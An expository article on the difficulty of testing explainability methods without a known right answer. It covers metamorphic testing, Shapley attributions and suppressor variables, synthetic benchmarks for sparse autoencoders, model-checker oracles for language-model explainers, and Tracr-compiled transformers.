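# The test oracle problem in validating explanation methods

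## Why an explanation of a model is hard to check

An explanation method, or explainer, takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually an input, and returns a claim about what drives the model's output or what its internal state contains. A bank might use one to tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against them, and a safety team might use one to look for a goal that does not appear in a language model's output. An explainer is software and can have faults, so someone ought to test it before relying on it. But testing software normally means comparing its output with the correct output, and for most models nobody knows the correct explanation.

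### The oracle problem in software testing

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle can be a formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person who knows what the output should be. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one is impractical. Elaine Weyuker called programs with this problem "non-testable programs". People write them to find an answer they don't already have.

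Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits. A tester who doesn't know the digits of sin(1.234) can't tell by looking whether the output is right. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. A property like this, which must hold between the outputs of two or more runs, is called a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the technique of testing programs with such relations. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. Confirming that a path is the shortest is impractical in a large network, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x.

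Passing such a check proves little, since a program that returns zero for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. Barr and colleagues compare any practical oracle D with a hypothetical ground-truth oracle G that always gives the right answer. They call D sound if it accepts only correct behaviour (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). The sine relation is complete because a correct program always passes, but it is far from sound because many wrong programs pass too.

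Testers can also use other substitutes for an oracle. One is a pseudo-oracle, an idea Weyuker developed with Davis, in which a different team independently writes a second version of the program. Where the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong. Another is a round trip, which runs the output through an inverse program and checks whether the original input comes back, as in arcsin(sin x) = x for x between −π/2 and π/2. *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu, Mang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of substitute matters, using a mistyped routine for the discrete Fourier transform, which turns a sequence of numbers into its frequency components. One test checks that adding a constant to the first input number adds the same constant to every output. The faulty routine passed because the mistyped factor has no effect on the first number. The round trip exposed the fault by returning the sequence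 1, 0, 1, 0 as 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32.

### The explainer as the program under test

Seca (2021) points out in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that the data serve as the oracle for a model's predictions. The tester holds back some labelled examples and counts how many the model gets right. These labels may contain errors, but the dataset has no labels at all for explanations. For example, photographs may be labelled "bird" without any record of which pixels or internal steps led a particular network to give that answer.

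*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) represents an explanation as a = E(f, x), where f is the model, x is an input with d features, E is the explainer and a is its output. In the paper, a is a list of d importance scores, but the same notation works when a is a diagram of components or a paragraph of text. The explainer takes the model as one of its inputs, so a test case is a pair (f, x). The correct output is a fact about f.

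That fact is usually unavailable because nobody wrote f's mechanism. Training adjusted a very large number of parameters until the outputs fitted the data, and it produced no specification of that mechanism. An explainer is meant to recover something the model's makers do not know, which makes it one of Weyuker's non-testable programs.

When software testers have no other way to tell whether an output is correct, they rely on a person's judgement, but this does not help much with explanations of a model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an interpretation matches the model's reasoning, since if they understood the model they would not need the interpretation. If a heat map for the "bird" photograph highlights the branch, the explainer may be broken, or it may be working and the model recognises birds by their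 branches. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, adds that a heat map that highlights the bird can come from a faulty explainer that hides a faulty model.

A few formal settings do offer an oracle. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests a language model that explains decisions made in a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an environment in which each action leads to new states with stated probabilities. A model checker, which computes exact properties of such systems, calculates the value of each state and ranks the actions available there, and the test compares the language model's answers with these results. But this oracle covers only facts about the best behaviour in the environment. A language model that gets these facts wrong has no sound basis for a faithful explanation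 of any policy acting there, but getting them right does not ensure that it will explain a given policy well.

### True of the data, the function or the mechanism

An explanation of a model can be correct in three senses. It can be true of the data, meaning the real-world process that produced the training examples. It can be true of the model's function, meaning the mapping from inputs to outputs. Or it can be true of the mechanism, meaning the steps the network uses to compute outputs from inputs. A test that uses the answer key for one of these can mark an explanation method as wrong even when it is correct about another.

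Shapley values, the game-theory method behind the popular explainer SHAP, show the gap between data and function. The method treats features as players who join a team one at a time, and it credits each with the change in the model's output when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. This requires deciding what the model's output is when only some features, a set S, have joined. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two answers. The observational version uses the expected output given the known features, E[f(x) | S], so the known features can carry information about the missing ones. The interventional version, E[f(x) | do(S)], sets the known features and breaks their link with the rest.

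Suppose a model returns its first feature, f(x) = x₁, and does not use x₂. The two features follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The interventional Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For the observational values, knowing x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0 to ρ, but x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a value of ρ/2 and x₁ a value of 1 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8, x₂ receives 40% of the credit even though the model does not use it.

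Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values assigned no importance to body mass index, while observational values assigned it some because it is correlated with features the model uses. Neither result is a fault, because the right method depends on whether the user needs to understand the model or the data. Loan applicants need to understand the model, and those who changed the features that interventional values ranked highest lowered their predicted risk of default far more than those who followed the observational ranking. A biologist studying drug response needs to understand the data. In a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined response to a drug, the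 observational ranking recovered more of the true ones.

The name of an explanation method may not settle which question it answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats an earlier count of at least four different quantities called the Shapley value, and recommends that researchers state which one they compute. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) hold that the correct explanation names the features that influence the model's prediction, even when the model has learned a spurious correlation.

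An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but be wrong about how the model computes them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 8 + 6 = 2. Some networks use the Clock algorithm, which places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Others, very similar in structure, use the Pizza algorithm, which works from the midpoint between the two positions, inside the circle. An explainer that reported "Clock" for a Pizza network would predict every sum correctly but describe the wrong algorithm. How wrong it would be depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for determining a number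 from its remainders, and differ only in lower-level details. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and to trace an unbroken causal chain from cause to effect. The modular-addition networks suggest that an explanation should also state its level of detail.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two should be kept separate. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

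An explainer can help people do their work without reflecting the model's reasoning, so measuring its usefulness is worthwhile but does not show whether its explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

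Tests that don't involve people also rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much existing work assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explainer that describes two models differently must be unfaithful if the models make the same predictions. The Clock and Pizza networks are a counterexample. They make the same predictions on modular addition but use different algorithms, so an explainer that correctly told them apart would fail the test.

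Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness shouldn't be judged as a plain yes or no. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate on some inputs. They would rather know how faithful a method is on particular tasks and kinds of input. This question was still open six years later. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the verdicts can change from one task or model to the next.

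### The main kinds of explainer

Attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to an output. The simplest version removes a feature, or a group of features, and records how much the output changes. SHAP averages such changes over many combinations of features. LIME, the other common method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input. For images and text, the scores usually appear as a heat map.

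Circuit discovery searches a network for a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. Researchers usually disable components, or replace their values with those from another input, and check whether the behaviour persists.

Several other methods start from activations, the vectors a model computes at each layer and position while processing an input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers treat these directions as the model's features and name each one after the inputs that activate it. The logit lens needs little or no training. It passes an activation from a middle layer straight to the model's final output step, which gives the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

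More recent explainers answer in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this on a model that plays Taboo, a game in which it must lead the user to a secret word ("tree") without saying it. The activation oracle names the word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such answers are hard to check because the explainer may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from the text alone. A correct answer may therefore reveal nothing that a reader of the text would have missed. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that turns the text back into an activation, which a tester can compare with the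 original.

Despite its name, an activation oracle is an explainer rather than a test oracle. It is therefore one of the programs under test, and its answers need checking as much as any other explainer's.

### What testers use instead of an oracle

Researchers who test explainers have borrowed most of their substitutes from software testing, and have added some that only make sense for trained models.

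| Substitute | What the tester does | What stands in for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Picks a model simple enough to analyse by hand | The result of the mathematics |
| Construction | Builds a network around a known program | The program |
| Planting | Trains a model to have a chosen behaviour | The chosen behaviour |
| Relations between runs | Changes the input or the model and runs the explainer again | A property that must link the outputs |
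| Controls | Randomises the model or the explainer | A difference from the random result |
| Agreement | Compares explainers, repeat runs or reconstructions | The other result, or the original activation |
| Prediction | Forecasts behaviour on new inputs from the explanation | What the model then does |

These substitutes address different questions. Researchers who build a network around a program know its mechanism in advance, while those who plant a behaviour know what the model does but not how, because training determines the mechanism. Prediction tests claims about the function a model computes. Controls guard against explanations that do not depend on training. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites findings that both SAEs and heat maps give plausible readings of networks with random weights. Some designs combine substitutes. The *Pando* (2026) benchmark,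 for example, plants a known decision tree in each model and scores tools by how much they improve predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs.

Researchers have not agreed on which of these to use, or on what score is good enough. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and kept the 362 that proposed a measure of explanation quality, or a variant of one, for use without human judges. They sorted the more than 400 measures in these papers into 41 groups. Half of the groups come from five papers or fewer, and eight come from a single paper. Faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, is the most common target. Eighteen groups address it directly and three more do so in part, yet the field has no accepted way to quantify it. Few measures come with a threshold for a good explanation. Natural-language explanations, the form that activation oracles and NLAs produce, have the least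 coverage. The reviewers found published measures for them in only two of the 41 groups, though they judged another 15 adaptable.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite several studies that tested measures of faithfulness and found many widely used ones unreliable and unstable from one experiment to another. They attribute this largely to the lack of an external reference. The oracle problem therefore applies to the measures too, since a measure of faithfulness is also a program whose correct output nobody knows.

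The largest group in the review, with 119 papers, avoids the problem by using datasets that come with a reference explanation. Some of these references are human annotations of where people think the evidence lies. Matching them measures plausibility, by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Testing faithfulness against a reference requires a model whose workings the tester already knows.

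## Cases small enough to work out the right answer

A tester can fully understand a model with two inputs and a single subtraction, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to work out what an explainer should return for it. However, this model has two correct explanations, and larger tests have the same problem.

### A model that subtracts noise

Suppose an instrument measures a quantity z but also picks up noise d, so its reading is x₁ = z + d. A second sensor picks up only the noise, x₂ = d, which is unrelated to z. A model can then predict z perfectly by subtracting one reading from the other:

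f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

Someone who saw only x₂ could do no better than guess at z. But a model without x₂ would have to estimate z from a noisy reading. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target, yet it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, work through a more general version, in which signal and noise can reach the inputs at different strengths. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

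When z = 2 and d = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, and the output is 2. To compute Shapley values, we set features that have not yet joined to zero, so the output starts at f(0, 0) = 0. If x₁ joins first, the output rises to 5, then falls by 3 when x₂ joins. In the other order, it falls to −3, then rises by 5. The contributions are the same in both orders, so the Shapley values are 5 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, which sum to the output.

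Integrated gradients, another attribution method, multiplies each input's distance from the baseline by the model's average slope for that input along the path from the baseline. That gives 5 × 1 and 3 × (−1), the same answer. LIME's linear fit is exact here because f is linear, and its weights are proportional to 1 and −1. All three methods give x₂ substantial credit.

### Two answer keys

The credit describes the function correctly, since setting x₂ to 0 while leaving x₁ at 5 changes the output from 2 to 5. An explanation that left x₂ out would get this wrong. But the credit is misleading about which features are related to z. Anyone who took the −3 to mean that a high x₂ is evidence of a low z would be wrong, because x₂ is no evidence about z. Wilming and colleagues define both sets of important features. The features that influence the model are {x₁, x₂}, and those that depend statistically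 on the target are {x₁}.

Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to subtract the right baseline. An explainer then correctly reports that sex influenced the diagnosis, but a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think that most uses of attribution need the second answer. Their requirement, which they call the statistical association property, is that any feature a method gives non-zero importance must be associated with the target. If a method lacks this property, a doctor who checks the highlighted features against medical knowledge might reject a sound model for relying on something irrelevant. A regulator who sees weight on a protected attribute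 might infer discrimination when the model is using that attribute to remove its influence from another input.

Advice based on explanations has the same weakness. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. If the subtraction model raises an alarm whenever its output is positive, the nearest point to (5, 3) on the boundary is (4, 4), so the advice is to lower x₁ by one and raise x₂ by one. Following it would turn off the alarm without changing z.

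Miró-Nicolau and colleagues would count the same attributions as correct, since they want an explanation to name whatever influences the prediction. Theirs is the better standard for testing whether an explainer reports what a model computes, and 5 and −3 meet it. Haufe and colleagues' objection is really about the inferences users draw from the attributions, and those inferences require facts about the data that the attributions do not contain.

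Even "what the function uses" can be unclear. If the noise itself rises from 3 to 4, both readings go up by one and the output is still 6 − 4 = 2. Editing the number x₂ alone changes the output, but a change in the noise that x₂ measures does not. Haufe and colleagues take such examples as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" has a settled meaning.

The observational Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues describe as true to the data, shrink the suppressor's share a lot but do not make it zero. Let z and d be independent normal variables with mean 0 and the same variance. Given x₁ = 5 alone, the expected output is 2.5, because on average half of the reading is noise. Given x₂ = 3 alone, it stays at 0. Given both, it is 2. Averaging over the two orders gives a share of (2.5 + 2)/2 = 2.25 to x₁ and (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25 to the suppressor, x₂.

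### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive what popular methods return in a noisier version of the problem. The target is one of two classes, and the noise terms in x₁ and x₂ have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. In the best possible linear classifier, the weight on x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on x₁. Whenever c is not zero, both versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor, x₂, as do LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records the loss of accuracy.

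Keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve this, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. In the sensor example, if x₂ recorded the noise at half strength, the model would have to double it before subtracting it.

Some methods do return zero for x₂. The Pattern method reports the covariance between each input and the model's output. For the subtraction model, the covariance of x₂ with f is the covariance of d with z, which is zero. FIRM measures how much the expected output varies with a feature, and knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output. Both methods use correlations in the training data, whereas most methods that assign importance to the suppressor use only the model.

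Tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy give better scores to methods that credit x₂, because removing x₂ raises the subtraction model's mean squared error from zero to the variance of d. Haufe and colleagues count this as a flaw in such tests, although the result is correct when judged by the function itself.

In the 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues also measured the effect on small images. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class was in the upper-left and upper-right. The upper-right corner contained no class signal, so its pixels could help a classifier only by cancelling the distracting pattern. They trained linear classifiers and scored each explainer by how reliably it ranked signal pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and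 1 is perfect.

When the signal was strongest and the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, Pattern and FIRM approached 1, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, and SHAP fell in between. Permutation importance assigned much less importance to the corner that held only signal than to the corner that held only distraction.

The answer key for these scores comes from the data alone, so a program that never examined the model and only correlated each pixel with the class could score highly. PatternNet, one of the best performers, produced maps for single images that barely resembled those images and closely matched its map for the whole dataset. A high score means that a method finds informative pixels, but it is weak evidence that the method describes the classifier.

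### What one small case can settle

The derivation has no training noise or uncertain labels, so one failure is enough to refute a general claim. The suppressor example refutes the claim that SHAP or LIME highlights only features related to the target. The refutation applies to larger models too, since a claim about all models includes the small ones. It does not show how often the problem occurs in practice, but Haufe and colleagues consider suppressors widespread in real data, with lighting and weather in photographs as likely examples.

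Passing such a test proves much less than failing one. Pattern gives the right answer for a linear model with normally distributed noise, but that doesn't show how it would handle interacting features, where people most want explanations. Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks with known answers can validate a method only partially, because no set of them covers every realistic situation.

The answer also depends on how the data arose. Suppose the function is still f = x₁ − x₂ and the inputs are still 5 and 3, but x₁ and x₂ are now independent quantities whose difference is the target, such as income and spending as determinants of savings. Both features are then related to the target, and the attributions of 5 and −3 are correct by either key. A model and an input are enough for a test case about the function, but a test case about the target also needs the process that generated the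 data, which the tester rarely knows outside synthetic examples.

### Manufactured activations for sparse autoencoders

An SAE makes a different sort of claim: that a model's activations are sums of certain directions. Nobody can derive the right directions for a real language model, but researchers can manufacture activations from directions they have chosen. They pick a large set of unit vectors dᵢ to serve as the true features. For each sample they decide which few features fire, draw a strength cᵢ for each, and add everything up:

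a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where b is a constant offset. They train an SAE on millions of these sums without showing it the vectors, and then count how many it has recovered.

Most experiments of this kind have been small, some with fewer than ten features, and researchers have tended to build a new one for each paper. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large standard version. Its main configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. On average, 34 features fire in a sample. The most common fires up to 40% of the time, and the rarest fires about once in 2,000 samples.

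The features also depend on one another. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". Features with the same parent never fire together. The benchmark then adds random correlations that make some features more likely to fire together.

Two scores measure how closely a trained SAE matches the truth. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares directions. Each learned direction wⱼ is paired with a different true direction dᵢ, using the pairing with the best total match, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity |wⱼ·dᵢ| over the pairs. A score of 1 means every learned direction lies exactly along a true one.

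Each learned direction has a unit, called a latent, that fires when the SAE detects that direction. F1 measures how well a latent's firings coincide with those of its matching true feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature was also firing, and recall is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent also fired. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over all latents.

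Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45.

| Type of SAE | What distinguishes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the total activation of its latents | Poor on all measures when the feature trees are deeper |
| BatchTopK | Keeps only the strongest activations in each batch | Middling, and close to JumpReLU |
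| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold below which a latent stays silent | Middling, and close to BatchTopK |
| Matryoshka | Must also reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone | Best MCC and F1, poor reconstruction |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time, subtracting each before the next | Best reconstruction, poor MCC and F1 |

The best F1, from a Matryoshka SAE, was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available.

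The Matching Pursuit result matters for any test that uses reconstruction in place of an oracle. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed its inputs better, but its MCC and F1 got worse. It used the overlaps to rebuild the activations without finding the features. On a real model, where only the reconstruction is visible, this would have looked like an improvement.

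Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, which is true in the benchmark, so a failure of that assumption can't explain a poor result. One objection is that an SAE with 4,096 latents has too few to give each of the 16,384 features its own, and so is under pressure to blend several into one. The researchers reply that SAEs for language models are in the same position, and that the goal is to separate features cleanly anyway.

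Success would be harder to interpret because real models may represent some concepts in ways that are not single directions, and no one knows how many features they have or how strongly those features depend on one another. The settings can change how SAE types rank. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths vary widely, the standard SAE had the best MCC of the five types.

### Using the known answer to test the metrics

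Developers of SAEs for language models can't compute MCC or F1, so they compare designs with proxy metrics, most often from the SAEBench suite. The synthetic features make it possible to check these proxies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests them on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench-16k, three deliberately damaged ones, and a perfect one built from the true directions. A good proxy should rank these SAEs in much the same order as a comparison with the true features would.

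Chanin rebuilt three proxies for the synthetic data. Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from only the k most informative latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N latents that matter most for one class and checks that detectors for related classes still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a detector trained on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. Two other SAEBench metrics need real language, so they can't be checked on synthetic data.

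The table gives the rank correlation of each proxy with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Proxy metric | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAE to be expected to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
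| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked real quality best, but its scores saturated. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP scores at the usual setting of 10 latents were unrelated to MCC, and TPP tracked quality better on features that the SAEs were not expected to contain. SCR seemed reasonable at 10 latents, but the perfect SAE still scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At 500 latents, worse SAEs tended to get higher SCR scores.

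These results changed when Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data with different firing rates or strengths. SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. TPP, which had looked useless, reached correlations between 0.65 and 0.77 when the damaged and perfect SAEs were included, compared with 0.18 for the original data on the same basis. Each variant had only five trained SAEs and four that were broken or perfect by design, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Still, the synthetic results alone would be weak evidence against TPP.

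Results from a real model support this. Chanin trained four SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With N = 500 latents switched off, both TPP and SCR fell as training continued, as if the SAEs were getting worse. Rerunning TPP on a single finished SAE with new random seeds also gave unstable scores at small N, with a standard deviation of 16% to 39% of the mean. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics and prefers a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

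Sparse probing can also miss faults. Chanin shuffled the output directions of an SAE for Gemma, so that each latent had the wrong one, and the score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. The score depends on which latents fire, not on their output directions. MCC would also miss this fault, because shuffling leaves the same set of directions to be matched. Even when the right answer is known, evaluators still have to decide which parts of an explanation to compare with it.

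### A model checker as the oracle

A tester can also compute the right answer for explanations written in words, if they describe a small, formally defined world. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* does this for language models that explain an agent's decisions. Its seven environments include a slippery grid with holes, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a stock-trading task and a dam-control task. For each environment, the model checker Storm computes the exact probability of eventually reaching the goal from every reachable state.

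The study breaks explanations down into claims that the checker can show to be true or false, and turns these into ten types of question. Some concern a single state, such as how likely the agent is to succeed from it. Others ask for the best action, the worst action or a full ranking of the actions. The rest compare or group several states, such as asking which of two is safer or whether a group contains a dead end, from which success is impossible.

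Some of these questions take an extra computation to answer. A state is a bottleneck if every successful route passes through it. To test for this, the checker blocks all exits from the state and recomputes the chance of reaching the goal from the start. If that chance drops to zero, the state is a bottleneck. The language model replies in a fixed format so that a program can grade the reply.

For each type of question, the researchers used up to 20 cases per environment, choosing those they expected to be hardest, such as states where only one of many actions is best. They compared three open-weight models with random guessing.

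| Answerer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, a reasoning model | 85% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 30% |
| Random guessing | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% | 57% |

The smallest model did worse than chance on these hard cases and about as well as chance (55% against 54%) on randomly chosen states. Finding a dead end in a group and naming the worst action were the hardest tasks, with average scores of 0.59 and 0.60. Both tasks matter for explanations because a common reason for an action is that the alternatives were worse.

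Scores differ widely between environments, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing and 0.98 on a water-jug puzzle, but 0.59 on scheduling jobs in a workshop, where guessing scored 0.53. The two puzzles are famous, so the model may have recalled solutions from its training text. Some scores also probably rest on very few cases. In four environments, the random answerer scored exactly 0 or 1 on which of two states was safer or more promising, which is next to impossible over 20 guesses.

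The researchers hope the results will indicate how far to trust the same language models in settings with no formal description to check against. Failures carry over to some extent, because if a model cannot find the worst action in a toy workshop, its results give no reason to believe its account of a real one. High scores are less informative, since rewording the description of an environment can change them and larger tasks may be harder.

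The ten types of question cover only the best possible behaviour, but the method could also be used to check claims about what a particular agent will do, including its mistakes. Fixing the agent's policy produces a simpler system that Storm can analyse in the same way. A tester still couldn't check claims about how the agent's network arrives at its choices, for the same reason that one can't distinguish a Clock network from a Pizza network by checking that its sums are correct. Checking those claims requires a network whose steps are known, such as one that the compiler Tracr builds from a written program.

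## Transformers built to contain a known program

A compiler normally translates source code into machine instructions. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, translates it into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) propose using these networks to test explanation methods, because a tester who has the source code knows which part of the network carries out each line.

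### A program made of transformer operations

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position. Together these vectors form the residual stream, a shared memory that every component reads from and adds its results to. Attention heads move information between positions by averaging values from some of those positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately.

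Tracr's source language, RASP, has instructions for both jobs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in 2021 as a way to reason about what transformers can compute. Its basic objects are sequence operations, or s-ops, which return one value per position. On the input "hello", the built-in s-op `tokens` returns h, e, l, l, o, and `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise operations change each value separately, so `3*indices` returns 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

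A program moves information between positions using `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares two s-ops under a condition and returns a grid of zeros and ones, in which each row marks the positions that one position should read from. `aggregate` then averages an s-op over the marked positions. If the s-op holds 10, 20, 30 and a row marks the first two positions, the result for that row is 15.

Lindner and colleagues' main example is frac_prevs, a three-line program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it works as follows.

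| Line of the program | Result | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | An MLP |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position marks itself and all earlier ones | The weights that decide where an attention head looks |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | The weights that decide what the same head copies |

### From the program to the weights

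Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It first draws a graph of the program, with `tokens` and `indices` as the sources, `is_x` in the middle and `frac_prevs` as the output. It then lists the values each node can take. `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and for inputs of up to three tokens `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. These lists are finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance.

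In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately. `is_x` is an elementwise operation, so it becomes an MLP that outputs 1 wherever the token is "x". The `select` and `aggregate` lines become a single attention head. A real head can't ignore a position completely, because its attention weights come from a softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Tracr therefore multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, which leaves almost no attention for unmarked positions. At the fourth position, the head gives a weight of about 1/4 to each of the four tokens. Two of them are "x", so the result is 1/2.

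The fourth step assigns these pieces to layers. The head uses the output of `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP, but a transformer's layers alternate between attention and MLP, starting with attention. The finished network therefore has four layers: Attention 1 (idle), MLP 1 (`is_x`), Attention 2 (`frac_prevs`) and MLP 2 (idle).

Next, Tracr assigns each s-op its own dimensions in the residual stream. The `frac_prevs` network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including each token's identity and position, a marker for the start of the sequence and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Finally, Tracr writes all this out as the weight matrices of a standard transformer, but without layer normalisation, the rescaling that most real models apply to the residual stream.

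### Scoring an explainer against the program

To test a circuit-discovery method, the tester gives it the compiled network and some inputs but not the program. The method returns the components it identifies as part of the computation. Suppose it returns MLP 1, Attention 2 and MLP 2, but the program uses only the first two. The method has found both components that the program uses, so its true positive rate is 1. It has also included one of the two components that the program doesn't use, so its false positive rate is 1/2.

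Scoring the connections, or edges, is stricter. If we count the input and the output as nodes too, this network has 15 possible edges from an earlier node to a later one. The program uses four: input to MLP 1, MLP 1 to Attention 2, input to Attention 2, and Attention 2 to output. A method that found the right components but missed the edge from the input to Attention 2, which carries the positions, would have a true positive rate of 1 on nodes and 3/4 on edges.

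Most methods have a setting that controls how many edges they keep. Testers usually try many settings, plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and report the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking.

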